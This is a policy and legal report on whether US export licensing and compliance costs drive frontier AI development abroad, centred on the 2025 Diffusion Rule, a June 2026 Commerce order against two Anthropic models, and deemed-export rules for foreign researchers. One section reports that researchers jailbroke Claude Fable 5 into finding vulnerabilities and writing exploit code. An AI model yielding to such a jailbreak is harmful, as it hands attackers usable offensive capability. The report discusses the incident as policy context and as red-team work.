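# Do export licensing and compliance costs push frontier AI development offshore or into permissionless projects?

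## The claim, and the rules and costs it refers to

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic in San Francisco, that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable yet built. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models over the internet. Other developers, including several leading Chinese companies, release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

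A US AI lab may need permission before it gives foreigners, including its own foreign employees, access to a model or to controlled technical information. It also has safety and reporting duties around each release. Complying costs money and time. Some labs and many critics of US export policy argue that these costs push AI development to other countries, or into open and decentralised projects that no authority licenses.

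### The argument

The strongest form of the claim is an argument about relative costs. A lab planning its next model can work under licence, build somewhere with lighter rules, or release the model in a way that needs nobody's approval. Each cost that a government adds to licensed work makes the alternatives cheaper by comparison, even if nothing about them has improved. If the added cost is high enough, some companies or researchers switch. Those with the least to lose go first, and they need not include the largest lab. They take skills and investors with them, which makes the alternative a little more attractive to those with slightly more to lose.

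The cost of staying licensed, C, consists of lawyers, testing, narrower hiring, and delay cost, which is the revenue and competitive position a lab loses while a model waits for permission or is off the market. The cost of switching, M, consists of new data centres, lost customers, staff who refuse to move, and whatever rules apply at the destination. A lab switches when C exceeds M. Hardly anyone would deny that a higher C brings a lab closer to switching. The disagreement is over how large M is and whether C comes close to it.

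M varies widely between industries. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines initial coin offerings, in which a venture raises money by selling digital tokens, after the US securities regulator signalled in July 2017 that its rules could cover them. Buyers anywhere could take part and sellers could operate from almost anywhere, so the cost of relocating was potentially low and a threat to leave was credible. The mechanism is the same for frontier AI, but a frontier model needs chips, electricity, capital and a large specialised staff, so M has to be estimated separately.

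A high C also doesn't always send work abroad. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which looks at ways around the European Union's AI Act, argues that high compliance costs give firms a reason to escape as much of the law as they can, while heavy fines give them a reason to obey its letter. Together, these pressures are likely to produce what the paper calls "avoision", conduct in the grey zone between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. A firm might redesign a product so that it falls just outside a legal definition, without moving any staff. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) lists similar adaptations, only some of which would support the claim: shifting functions to another organisation or country, passing risk to downstream users, and swapping a regulated practice for a less visible one.

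### Three kinds of rule

**Export licensing.** The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules that determine which civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology need a licence to be sent abroad or provided to foreign persons. Dual-use items have both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the regulations and grants the licences. BIS defines a licence as its authorization for an export, a re-export from one foreign country to another, or another regulated activity.

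BIS's *Part 734* distinguishes between being "subject to the EAR" and needing a licence. An item is subject to the EAR if it falls within the bureau's jurisdiction, which covers nearly everything in the United States. It needs a licence only if another part of the regulations requires one, and even then a licence exception, a standing permission with conditions attached, may cover the transaction. So the cost to a lab depends on which of its products and know-how the government decides to control, and for which recipients.

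Software and knowledge can be exports, just as physical goods can. The regulations define an "item" as a commodity, software or technology, where "technology" means roughly the technical information someone needs to develop, make or use a thing. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, sending an item out of the country "in any manner" is an export, so emailing a file abroad counts, as does shipping a crate. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide to these terms, lists conversations, video sessions and cloud downloads among the ways to export. The reasoning is that a design file or a good explanation can give a foreign recipient the same ability as the machine itself.

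These rules are much harder to apply to AI models sold as an online service than to files sent abroad. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) observes that export law developed around discrete transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another, whereas a model answers anyone, anywhere, at any time. Tech Policy Press noted that the weights stay in the United States. Hoefer asks whether the export is the weights, the computation behind each answer, or the capability itself.

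**Deemed-export rules.** An export can happen without anything leaving the country. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is, broadly, someone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee; the term also covers foreign companies and governments. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* covers discussing the technology with a foreign person, or letting them inspect an item if the inspection reveals the technology. If an Indian engineer on a work visa reads controlled source code in San Francisco, the law treats that as an export to India. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled form that a computer runs directly. If exports to a country require a licence, a lab may therefore also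 need one to hire that country's citizens.

**Deployment compliance** is the work a lab must do to release and run a model lawfully, such as risk assessments, reports, audits and government review. California's SB 53 is a fairly light example. According to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, it requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety and security protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) groups it with New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, a voluntary federal review before release, and the EU AI Act, which requires risk assessment, adversarial testing and incident reporting for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The EU's duties apply to models on the European market,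 so a lab can't avoid them by moving its offices.

### What a lab can do

A lab that faces a costly rule can comply, withhold or delay a product, publish the weights, or relocate. People who warn that regulation will "drive AI away" often fail to distinguish these responses, though they have very different effects.

Compliance is the least dramatic response. The lab applies for licences, screens staff, files reports and carries on. This can still change what happens abroad. Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presents the choice as a decision tree. A firm facing new EU rules first decides whether to stay in the European market. If it stays, it decides whether to sell one compliant product everywhere or a separate version for Europe. It is more likely to stay if the EU market is large, and more likely to choose a single product if Europe makes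 up a large share of its sales. When a firm sells one compliant product everywhere, a strict rule in one place raises standards elsewhere, which is nearly the opposite of what the claim predicts.

Withholding leaves the company where it is and takes the product away from some or all of its customers. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two models, the company complied by switching both off for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The immediate loss here is delay cost. The lab and its research have not moved, although its customers may go elsewhere.

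Publishing a model's weights can avoid the need for an export licence. Unclassified software or technology counts as "published" if anyone can obtain it and is free to pass it on, and published material is generally not subject to the EAR, though BIS makes exceptions for some encryption software and for files used to make firearms. In principle, a lab might therefore need a licence to send a file to one customer in Germany but not to post the same file for the whole world. After publishing, however, the lab can't recall the weights or charge everyone who runs them, and safety laws may still apply to the release.

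Relocation means moving headquarters, staff, computing or training to another country. A lab can move one of these without the others, and the legal result depends on which. Moving the headquarters abroad doesn't move the chips, and researchers in California remain under US law even if training takes place in a foreign data centre. Model weights are a particular problem for a lab trying to avoid US export rules, because taking them out of the country is itself an export, and US-origin items remain subject to the EAR wherever they are. The regulations also cover some foreign-made software that contains controlled US software. For many products, this applies when the controlled US software exceeds 10 or 25 per cent of the product's value, depending on the destination. To be fully free of US export rules, a lab would have to rebuild much of its technology from scratch.

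### Activity can move while the company stays

Displacement is a different process, in which a regulated company stays where it is while customers or projects shift to less regulated rivals. Suppose a European bank worries that the US government might suddenly cut off its access to its AI supplier, so it installs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers. The supplier loses some use and revenue, even though no lab has moved and no engineer has changed jobs.

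People voiced this fear after the June order. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported a warning from Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, that it is "never a good idea to have one option". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some uses, especially when customers can run them on their own terms. But he doubted that any other country was close enough in chips and data centres to make Washington reconsider. The worry predates controls on models. Commenting on the chip controls of October 2023, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security spoke of the risk of giving global companies a reason to "de-Americanize supply chains" (CNAS, 2023).

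When customers switch to a rival, development shifts too only if their business strengthens the rival's next model, through revenue, investment or outside engineers improving its tools. This is uncertain for open-weight models, because someone who downloads a free model and runs it privately may pay its developer nothing.

### Offshore and permissionless

The claim names two destinations that have little in common. Offshore development happens under another government, which has its own rules. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out, for instance, that China requires a security assessment and a filing before a company offers a generative AI service to the public. Permissionless development means building or running models without needing approval from a government or a central operator, and it could take place entirely inside the United States. One example is running downloaded weights on a home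 computer. A more ambitious example is decentralised training, in which many separately owned machines train a single model over the ordinary internet.

Evidence that development is moving offshore is therefore poor evidence that it is becoming permissionless, and vice versa. To show that it is moving offshore, one would look for companies re-registering abroad, training runs in foreign data centres and researchers changing country, and then check whether US rules were the cause. The permissionless claim also depends on whether projects without a central operator can train anything near the frontier. People cite Chinese open-weight models in support of both claims, but companies under Chinese regulation develop these models in the ordinary centralised way, and only the people who download them need no permission.

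### Who makes the claim, and who disputes it

Labs tend to make this claim when they are fighting a particular bill. Opposing SB 1047, a 2024 California proposal that would have required safety protocols from developers of the largest models, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". It also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California". OpenAI asked for federal rules in place of state ones, so its letter is better read as a case against state regulation than as a prediction that AI would leave the country. According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, answered that leaving California would achieve nothing because the bill covered any company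 doing business there. A year later, OpenAI (2025) asked Californian officials to imagine the Space Race with the state's aerospace industry held back by regulation, which is an argument more about speed than about companies leaving.

Critics of export controls are a more mixed group. Axios (2025) reported industry fury over the Biden administration's last framework for controlling advanced chips and models, and opponents quoted by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) predicted damage to the global AI market. Graylin and Rosenwasser accept only half of the claim. They think export controls lead foreign customers to look for open and Chinese models, but they reject the idea that sensible safety regulation at home would hold US labs back.

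In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Abiri makes the fullest case against the idea that regulation slows AI. He calls this idea the "low drag assumption" and identifies three mechanisms in it: compliance takes money from research, review delays products until they are out of date, and talent and capital leave for places with fewer rules. According to Abiri, OpenAI has warned that AI development will move to countries with minimal oversight through "regulatory arbitrage", the practice of choosing a jurisdiction for its lighter rules. He also quotes a submission to a British consultation in which OpenAI said that companies decide where to train partly on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance".

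Abiri replies that a predictable rule can lower costs. A company can plan around a known procedure with fixed deadlines, while vague liability and sporadic enforcement make planning difficult. He cites the regulation of finance, medicines and the environment as support, and concedes that badly designed rules do real harm. His defence fits deployment compliance much better than export licensing, because a clear review timetable may well help a lab plan a launch but doesn't help a lab that the government has forbidden to serve its foreign customers.

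## How US export licensing came to cover AI models

Until 2025 the US government used export controls on AI mostly to restrict hardware. BIS began limiting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022 and kept adding to the limits, but a lab needed no export licence to offer a model to foreign customers. The government has since tried to license the models themselves, by two different methods. In January 2025 BIS published a rule on the weights of any sufficiently large closed model, but never enforced it. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary sent Anthropic an order by letter that covered two named models.

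### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. Its aim was a "trusted technology ecosystem" that would keep adversaries away from advanced AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Most of the rule concerned chips. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) says it required a licence to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy them. The rule also added model weights to the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of items that BIS licenses, under the code 4E091.

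Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, category 4E091 covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, so a lab could work out for itself whether a model was covered. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to perform that many.

A developer above the threshold needed a licence to send the weights to any other country, including allies. A licence exception removed most of the burden for companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 allied countries and territories. Everyone else had to apply, and BIS would presume denial, meaning it would refuse unless the applicant persuaded it otherwise. Chip buyers in most countries got easier treatment, because BIS presumed approval until the country had used up a quota. BIS kept a presumption of denial for China and other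 countries under a US arms embargo.

The rule also covered weights that had never been in the United States. It used a foreign direct product rule, a type of provision that extends US jurisdiction to things made abroad with US technology, even if they contain no US parts. In this case, the technology was the chips used for training. If a company in Dubai trained a model above the threshold on advanced chips subject to US controls, it would need permission from Washington to send a copy of the weights to a partner in India. BIS also warned cloud companies that renting out computers to help train a model of this size was a "red flag" if the customer or its parent was headquartered in certain countries. Exporters are supposed to resolve red flags before going ahead.

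The rule would probably have cost a US lab little. It covered weights, and BIS had long held that using software remotely is not an export, so a lab that kept its weights in US data centres could have continued serving foreign customers over the internet. The rule would have affected it mainly if it wanted to put copies of the weights in foreign data centres. Moving abroad would have gained a lab little, because the foreign direct product rule also applied to weights trained abroad on controlled chips. In the earlier cost comparison, the rule raised M, the cost of switching, as well as C.

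### An unenforced rule on the books

None of this took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), and the Trump administration stepped in two or three days before that. Commerce announced in a press release that it had told its officials not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It said the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies with new requirements. Chip companies and allied governments had also protested, the allies partly because the rule put so many of them in the middle tier.

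The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect despite the press release. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that Commerce had issued two versions of the release, one saying that it had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department finished a formal rulemaking. GAO also concluded that the policy of not enforcing the rule was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress.

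On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed 4E091 and most of the rest of the framework. The provision on weights made abroad therefore no longer applies to anything. For the eighteen months before that, the US licence requirement for frontier model weights was valid law, but officials had orders to ignore it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a lack of clarity throughout that time about which parts of the framework companies could still rely on.

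Export regulations therefore contained a control on model weights, 4E091, in June 2026, when Commerce decided to act against two models, but Commerce used other powers. Reviving a rule that the administration had publicly condemned would have been awkward, and 4E091 would not have applied anyway, because Anthropic was selling access and keeping the weights.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then jailbroke Fable, using particular prompts to get past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and in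 one case wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, telephoned the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, about it on Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which draws partly on a source at Anthropic, the company received a call at 1 pm Eastern Time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, a letter followed, and users had lost Fable by about 10 pm. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, by Anthropic's account, and took effect immediately. Law firms later wrote that the company had 90 minutes to comply, but that deadline came from the call.

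The letter came from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to the text quoted in the News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic had to apply, until further notice, for an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any destination or making it available to any foreign person anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for failing to comply. This was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for something that didn't need one before. Lutnick cited two legal authorities. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows such letters where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows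 interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

The stated reason was officials' fear that the models could be diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Lutnick did not name any such user or describe an incident, and Anthropic had to infer that the jailbreak had prompted the order.

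The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but the company cut everyone off because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address gives a user's rough location and a payment card gives a billing address, but the order depended on legal status. It treated a Canadian on a work visa in Seattle as a foreign person, but not a US citizen in Toronto. Many people reached the models through another company's software, where Anthropic might know only which business held the account. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality data. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) presumes it did so because of the directive.

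Commerce lifted the order in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff, but left Fable 5 under the full restriction. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes him attributing the decision to a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented". Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July.

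According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick's letter tied the withdrawal to three commitments: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company did not meet its commitments. Anthropic separately promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing for joint testing. It also trained a new classifier, an automated filter that screens requests. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did.

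### The government's account and the company's

Administration officials blamed Anthropic for the controls. In Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official says the company's reaction to the warnings led to them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a similar account on the record, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. He said that the government told Anthropic about the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Another official told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

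Anthropic replied that the government had tested Fable before release and explicitly approved it, and that the jailbreak was minor. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but said this order had not met that standard.

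In both accounts, the government asked for the model's withdrawal on Friday and Anthropic declined. The accounts differ over whether the finding was serious enough to justify the request, and almost all the public evidence on that question comes from Anthropic. The company also says that the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which fits poorly with a charge of recklessness. But testing whether weaker models can repeat one demonstration doesn't show what else the same bypass might have allowed, and officials may have been considering that. Another lab could not tell from either account what kind of finding, at what severity, would get its own model withdrawn.

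### Whether using a model is an export

The lawyer Brian Egan raised the main legal questions before the letter became public, in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. He asked which authority Commerce was using, why it had singled out Anthropic, what the company had to do to end the restriction, and whether other developers' models might have similar weaknesses and face similar orders. Egan noted that Commerce has often used "is informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, and that broader public restrictions often follow. He called the breadth of this letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world. He also noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February after a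 dispute over military uses of its models.

Egan had expected Commerce to rely on its powers over weapons of mass destruction, but in the published letter it cited other provisions as its authority. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes several difficulties those provisions created for lawyers.

It is unclear whether the EAR can control an AI model. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick didn't identify that item. The regulatory definition includes the word "models", but that wording dates back to at least 1996.

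The larger difficulty is that BIS held, in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting foreigners use software on a remote server is not an export so long as they receive no code or controlled technology. Companies relied on those opinions to build their cloud businesses, and BIS still had them on its website in June. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar conclusion from the definition of a deemed export, which requires a "release" that reveals the technology. Someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

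Commerce's best answer is probably distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese labs do this. If enough answers let a rival rebuild much of the model, then giving it access resembles a slow transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay counters that the EAR exclude object code from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested instead that an answer counts as technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. That theory would fit an answer that explained how to build a controlled weapon, but Lutnick's order covered the models as a whole and mentioned no particular outputs.

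The order is also broader than the power cited for it. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence users in listed countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing such users, but knows of no precedent for using that fear to justify a worldwide requirement that covers users such as a Danish hospital.

One customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, which has staff in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to annul the directive as beyond the Commerce Department's powers. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. In a letter of 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) had asked the department for every authority it relied on and its framework for future actions. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required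 none, S&P Global (2026) reported. Under the law as it stood in June, the argument that access is an export looks weak. That was little help to Anthropic on the night of 12 June, because a company that ignores a licence requirement faces penalties if it loses in court.

### Working under a standing licence

The June directive lasted 18 days, so Anthropic never had to run a business under it. A permanent requirement would make a lab do several things it doesn't do now.

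A lab would first have to classify each model. Under the Diffusion Rule, that meant counting training operations. The June letter named two products, which leaves the lab to decide whether the requirement also covers an update to either product or a smaller model trained on its answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could settle this by publishing technical criteria under 0Y521, a holding category for newly controlled items.

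The lab would then have to screen users, which would also create work for its customers. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, writing on Mondaq, point out that compliance extends beyond the login page to requests through an application programming interface (API), by which one program calls another, and to internal tools and autonomous agents that pass data to the model. Suppose a New York bank builds a controlled model into its research software. A French analyst on a work visa who uses that software may be receiving a deemed export without knowing which model it runs on. The lab would have to write nationality checks into its contracts and trust the bank to carry them out.

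An individually validated licence covers particular transactions with particular recipients. Anthropic could manage applications for a few hundred organisations, but not realistically for the hundreds of millions of people it had made Fable available to. In practice, it would stop serving foreign consumers and sell to a list of approved institutions, much like the list attached to Lutnick's letter of 26 June.

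It would also have to wait for a decision on its application. The EAR give the government 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, and the clock can stop while officials wait for more information. A frontier model may lose its lead within months, so a 90-day wait matters more to its developer than to a machine-tool maker whose product sells for ten years. Finally, exporters must keep records of their transactions for five years. If access to a model is an export, it is unclear whether the developer would have to keep a record of each contract, each user account or every answer the model gives.

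All of this would add to C. Much of it would be fixed cost, which a large lab can spread over far more revenue than a small one.

### Planning for a rule and planning for a letter

A company can plan for a published rule. Under the Diffusion Rule, a lab would have known the threshold before it started training, and it had four months between publication and the compliance date to hire lawyers, move weights or lobby for changes. An order to one company gives it no such time to prepare. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticised the directive for having no published criteria, and Cato Institute wrote that labs would be "constantly looking over their shoulder" for the next creative use of the law. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases, because none of them can rule out a narrow jailbreak.

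The direct cost of this uncertainty may still be small on average. If p is the chance that a launch ends in a withdrawal, d the number of days the model stays off the market, and r the daily revenue it would have earned, the expected loss per launch is p × d × r. With d at 18 and a purely illustrative p of one in fifty, the expected loss is 0.36r, or about a third of one day's revenue. Most firms could absorb that, but nobody knows p, and the letter set no limit on d. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing only weeks earlier, at a valuation above $900 billion, and investors considering such a listing care a good deal about how bad a withdrawal could be. The risk also affects customers, and HSF Kramer advises businesses that rely on US models to review their contracts and prepare for a sudden loss of access.

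A published rule can be unpredictable too. The Diffusion Rule was already law when a press release left it without practical effect. The chip rule of November 2026 took effect three days after BIS made it public, and Morrison Foerster says that some of its contents came as a surprise. Data centres already serving Chinese companies did get 90 days to obtain a licence. A letter also has advantages. An official who believes that a model already on sale is dangerous can't wait for a rulemaking. A count of training operations is easy to plan around but is a poor guide to whether a model can break into a power grid, whereas Lutnick's order at least responded to something the model had done.

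Anthropic's response to the uncertainty bears on the claim that such costs drive labs away. It moved closer to the government instead of suing or threatening to leave. It offered early access, shared threat intelligence and dedicated staff, and in return it got its models back in under three weeks. HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may work faster than litigation. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), from the law firm Spencer Fane, is less optimistic, as its title suggests. A company that can lower p by pleasing officials has a reason to stay close to them, which gives the officials bargaining power that no published rule would give them.

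In October 2026, the Pentagon official Emil Michael said that export controls could keep AI labs in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). No further order against a model had become public by early December 2026, but Commerce may have sent others, because "is informed" letters are private. The June letter became known only because Anthropic announced it and reporters obtained copies. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 release at the government's request, without a licence requirement.

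BIS has published one major change since then, the November rule. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will rent large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), reads the rule as narrowing the old position on remote access without fully overturning it. Because the licence applies to the physical chip, BIS did not have to argue, as Lutnick had to in his letter, that using a computer from abroad is an export.

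## Rules on foreign researchers inside US labs

Chip makers, defence contractors and universities have worked for decades under the deemed-export rule, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export. The rule could matter more to frontier labs, because many leading AI researchers in the United States come from abroad.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a finding by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that roughly 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites data from the think tank MacroPolo showing that 38 per cent of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and similar major AI conferences had a first degree from China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier.

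Neither study counts foreign persons in the legal sense. A researcher born and educated in Beijing who is now a US permanent resident could appear in both figures, but the rule doesn't apply to her. An American who studied at Oxford might count as foreign-educated. Conference authors also include many academics who have never worked at a lab. The share of a lab's staff that the rule could affect is therefore probably well below 70 per cent, but company-level figures aren't public.

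### Which country, and when a licence is needed

Under BIS's rules, someone can cause a release through a conversation, an inspection or the use of "access information", such as a password or decryption key. An administrator who unlocks a controlled code repository for a foreign colleague needs the same authorisation as one who emails the files.

The lab then has to work out which country the release counts as an export to. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* say that for someone with ties to several foreign countries, the most recent citizenship or permanent residency generally determines the country. An engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, so the lab needs a licence only if sending the same technology to Canada would require one. It might need a licence for a Chinese citizen doing the same job.

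The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are stricter. They cover weapons and the technical data behind them. According to Boston College, releasing that data to someone counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. Under the ITAR, the Canadian engineer's access is therefore an export to China as well as Canada, and according to Just Security, the State Department's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. But nationality alone is not always decisive, because one provision permits certain transfers if the employer screens staff for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel or continuing business ties.

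Compliance mistakes can lead to large civil fines. *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (Upadhyay, 2026) puts the maximum under the EAR at about $374,000 per violation or an alternative amount, whichever is greater, and the maximum under the ITAR at more than $1.2 million. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

### When the model is uncontrolled but its answers may not be

In early December 2026, no published export rule applied specifically to the weights of frontier models. Just Security argues that labs still have a deemed-export problem, because a model's answer can be controlled technology. For example, a lab might test an unreleased model with its safeguards off to find out how much it could help someone build a chemical weapons plant. If the model writes a detailed design for equipment that BIS controls, and a foreign employee is running the test, the lab may have exported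 the design to that employee's country the moment it appeared on the screen.

The previous section described a similar theory about public access to models. It is more persuasive inside a lab, where models are often more capable and less restricted than the public versions, and where some tests are meant to draw out dangerous answers. But it is still a legal argument with limits. Published information is generally outside the EAR, so an answer that only repeats a textbook shouldn't need a licence. However, nobody knows what a model will write until it has written it, and a lab can't always tell beforehand whether an answer would fall under the EAR or the ITAR.

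Companies can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security to classify an item. According to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, the average response that year took 201 days, over five times as long as the average licence decision.

### Technology control plans

Companies in other industries handle the problem with a technology control plan, which is a set of written procedures for who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. BIS looks for management commitment, physical and information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security proposes adapting these plans for AI labs.

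The plan would first sort jobs by how much harm someone could do with the access each job provides. Most employees never need controlled information. A smaller group queries unreleased models or runs tests involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A few people can copy the raw weights or disable a model's safeguards.

Screening would follow the same tiers. For most staff, the lab would check immigration status and government lists of restricted parties. It would review the foreign contacts of people who run sensitive tests. For the few with access to weights, it could borrow from the government's guidelines for security clearances, which cover foreign influence and financial vulnerability. It could also keep checking these people after hiring them.

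An aerospace company can record who opened which drawing, but an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in any file. Just Security therefore recommends that AI labs log employees' prompts and the model's responses. The log deters misuse and gives the lab a record if it has to report a violation. It would also contain controlled information, so the lab would need to restrict who reads it.

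Staff would need training to recognise a possibly controlled answer, stop, and report it before passing it to a colleague. In a self-audit, the lab would compare its list of approved people with the permissions on its systems and check for job or visa changes missing from the list.

Companies do much of this compliance work without supervision. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) found that BIS had no programme for assessing whether firms' internal controls worked. BIS officials said that companies have their own reasons to protect valuable technology. A lab does have such reasons to protect its model weights, but it has less commercial reason to care whether one of its testers reads a design for someone else's equipment.

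Screening can also conflict with employment law. California requires employers that use an outside firm's investigative report on a candidate to disclose the nature of the inquiry, get written permission and offer the candidate a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't share a counterintelligence assessment with its subject.

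### From job offer to licence

Suppose a San Francisco lab offers a job to Chen, a Chinese citizen finishing a doctorate at an American university. She would help test unreleased models. Some of the work involves unpublished design data for chemical-plant equipment, and sending that data to China would require a licence.

Before a foreign researcher can start work on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, the lab sponsoring her must certify on the petition either that her job needs no export licence or that it will obtain one before giving her access to the technology. To certify this honestly, the lab must already have classified the technology she will use.

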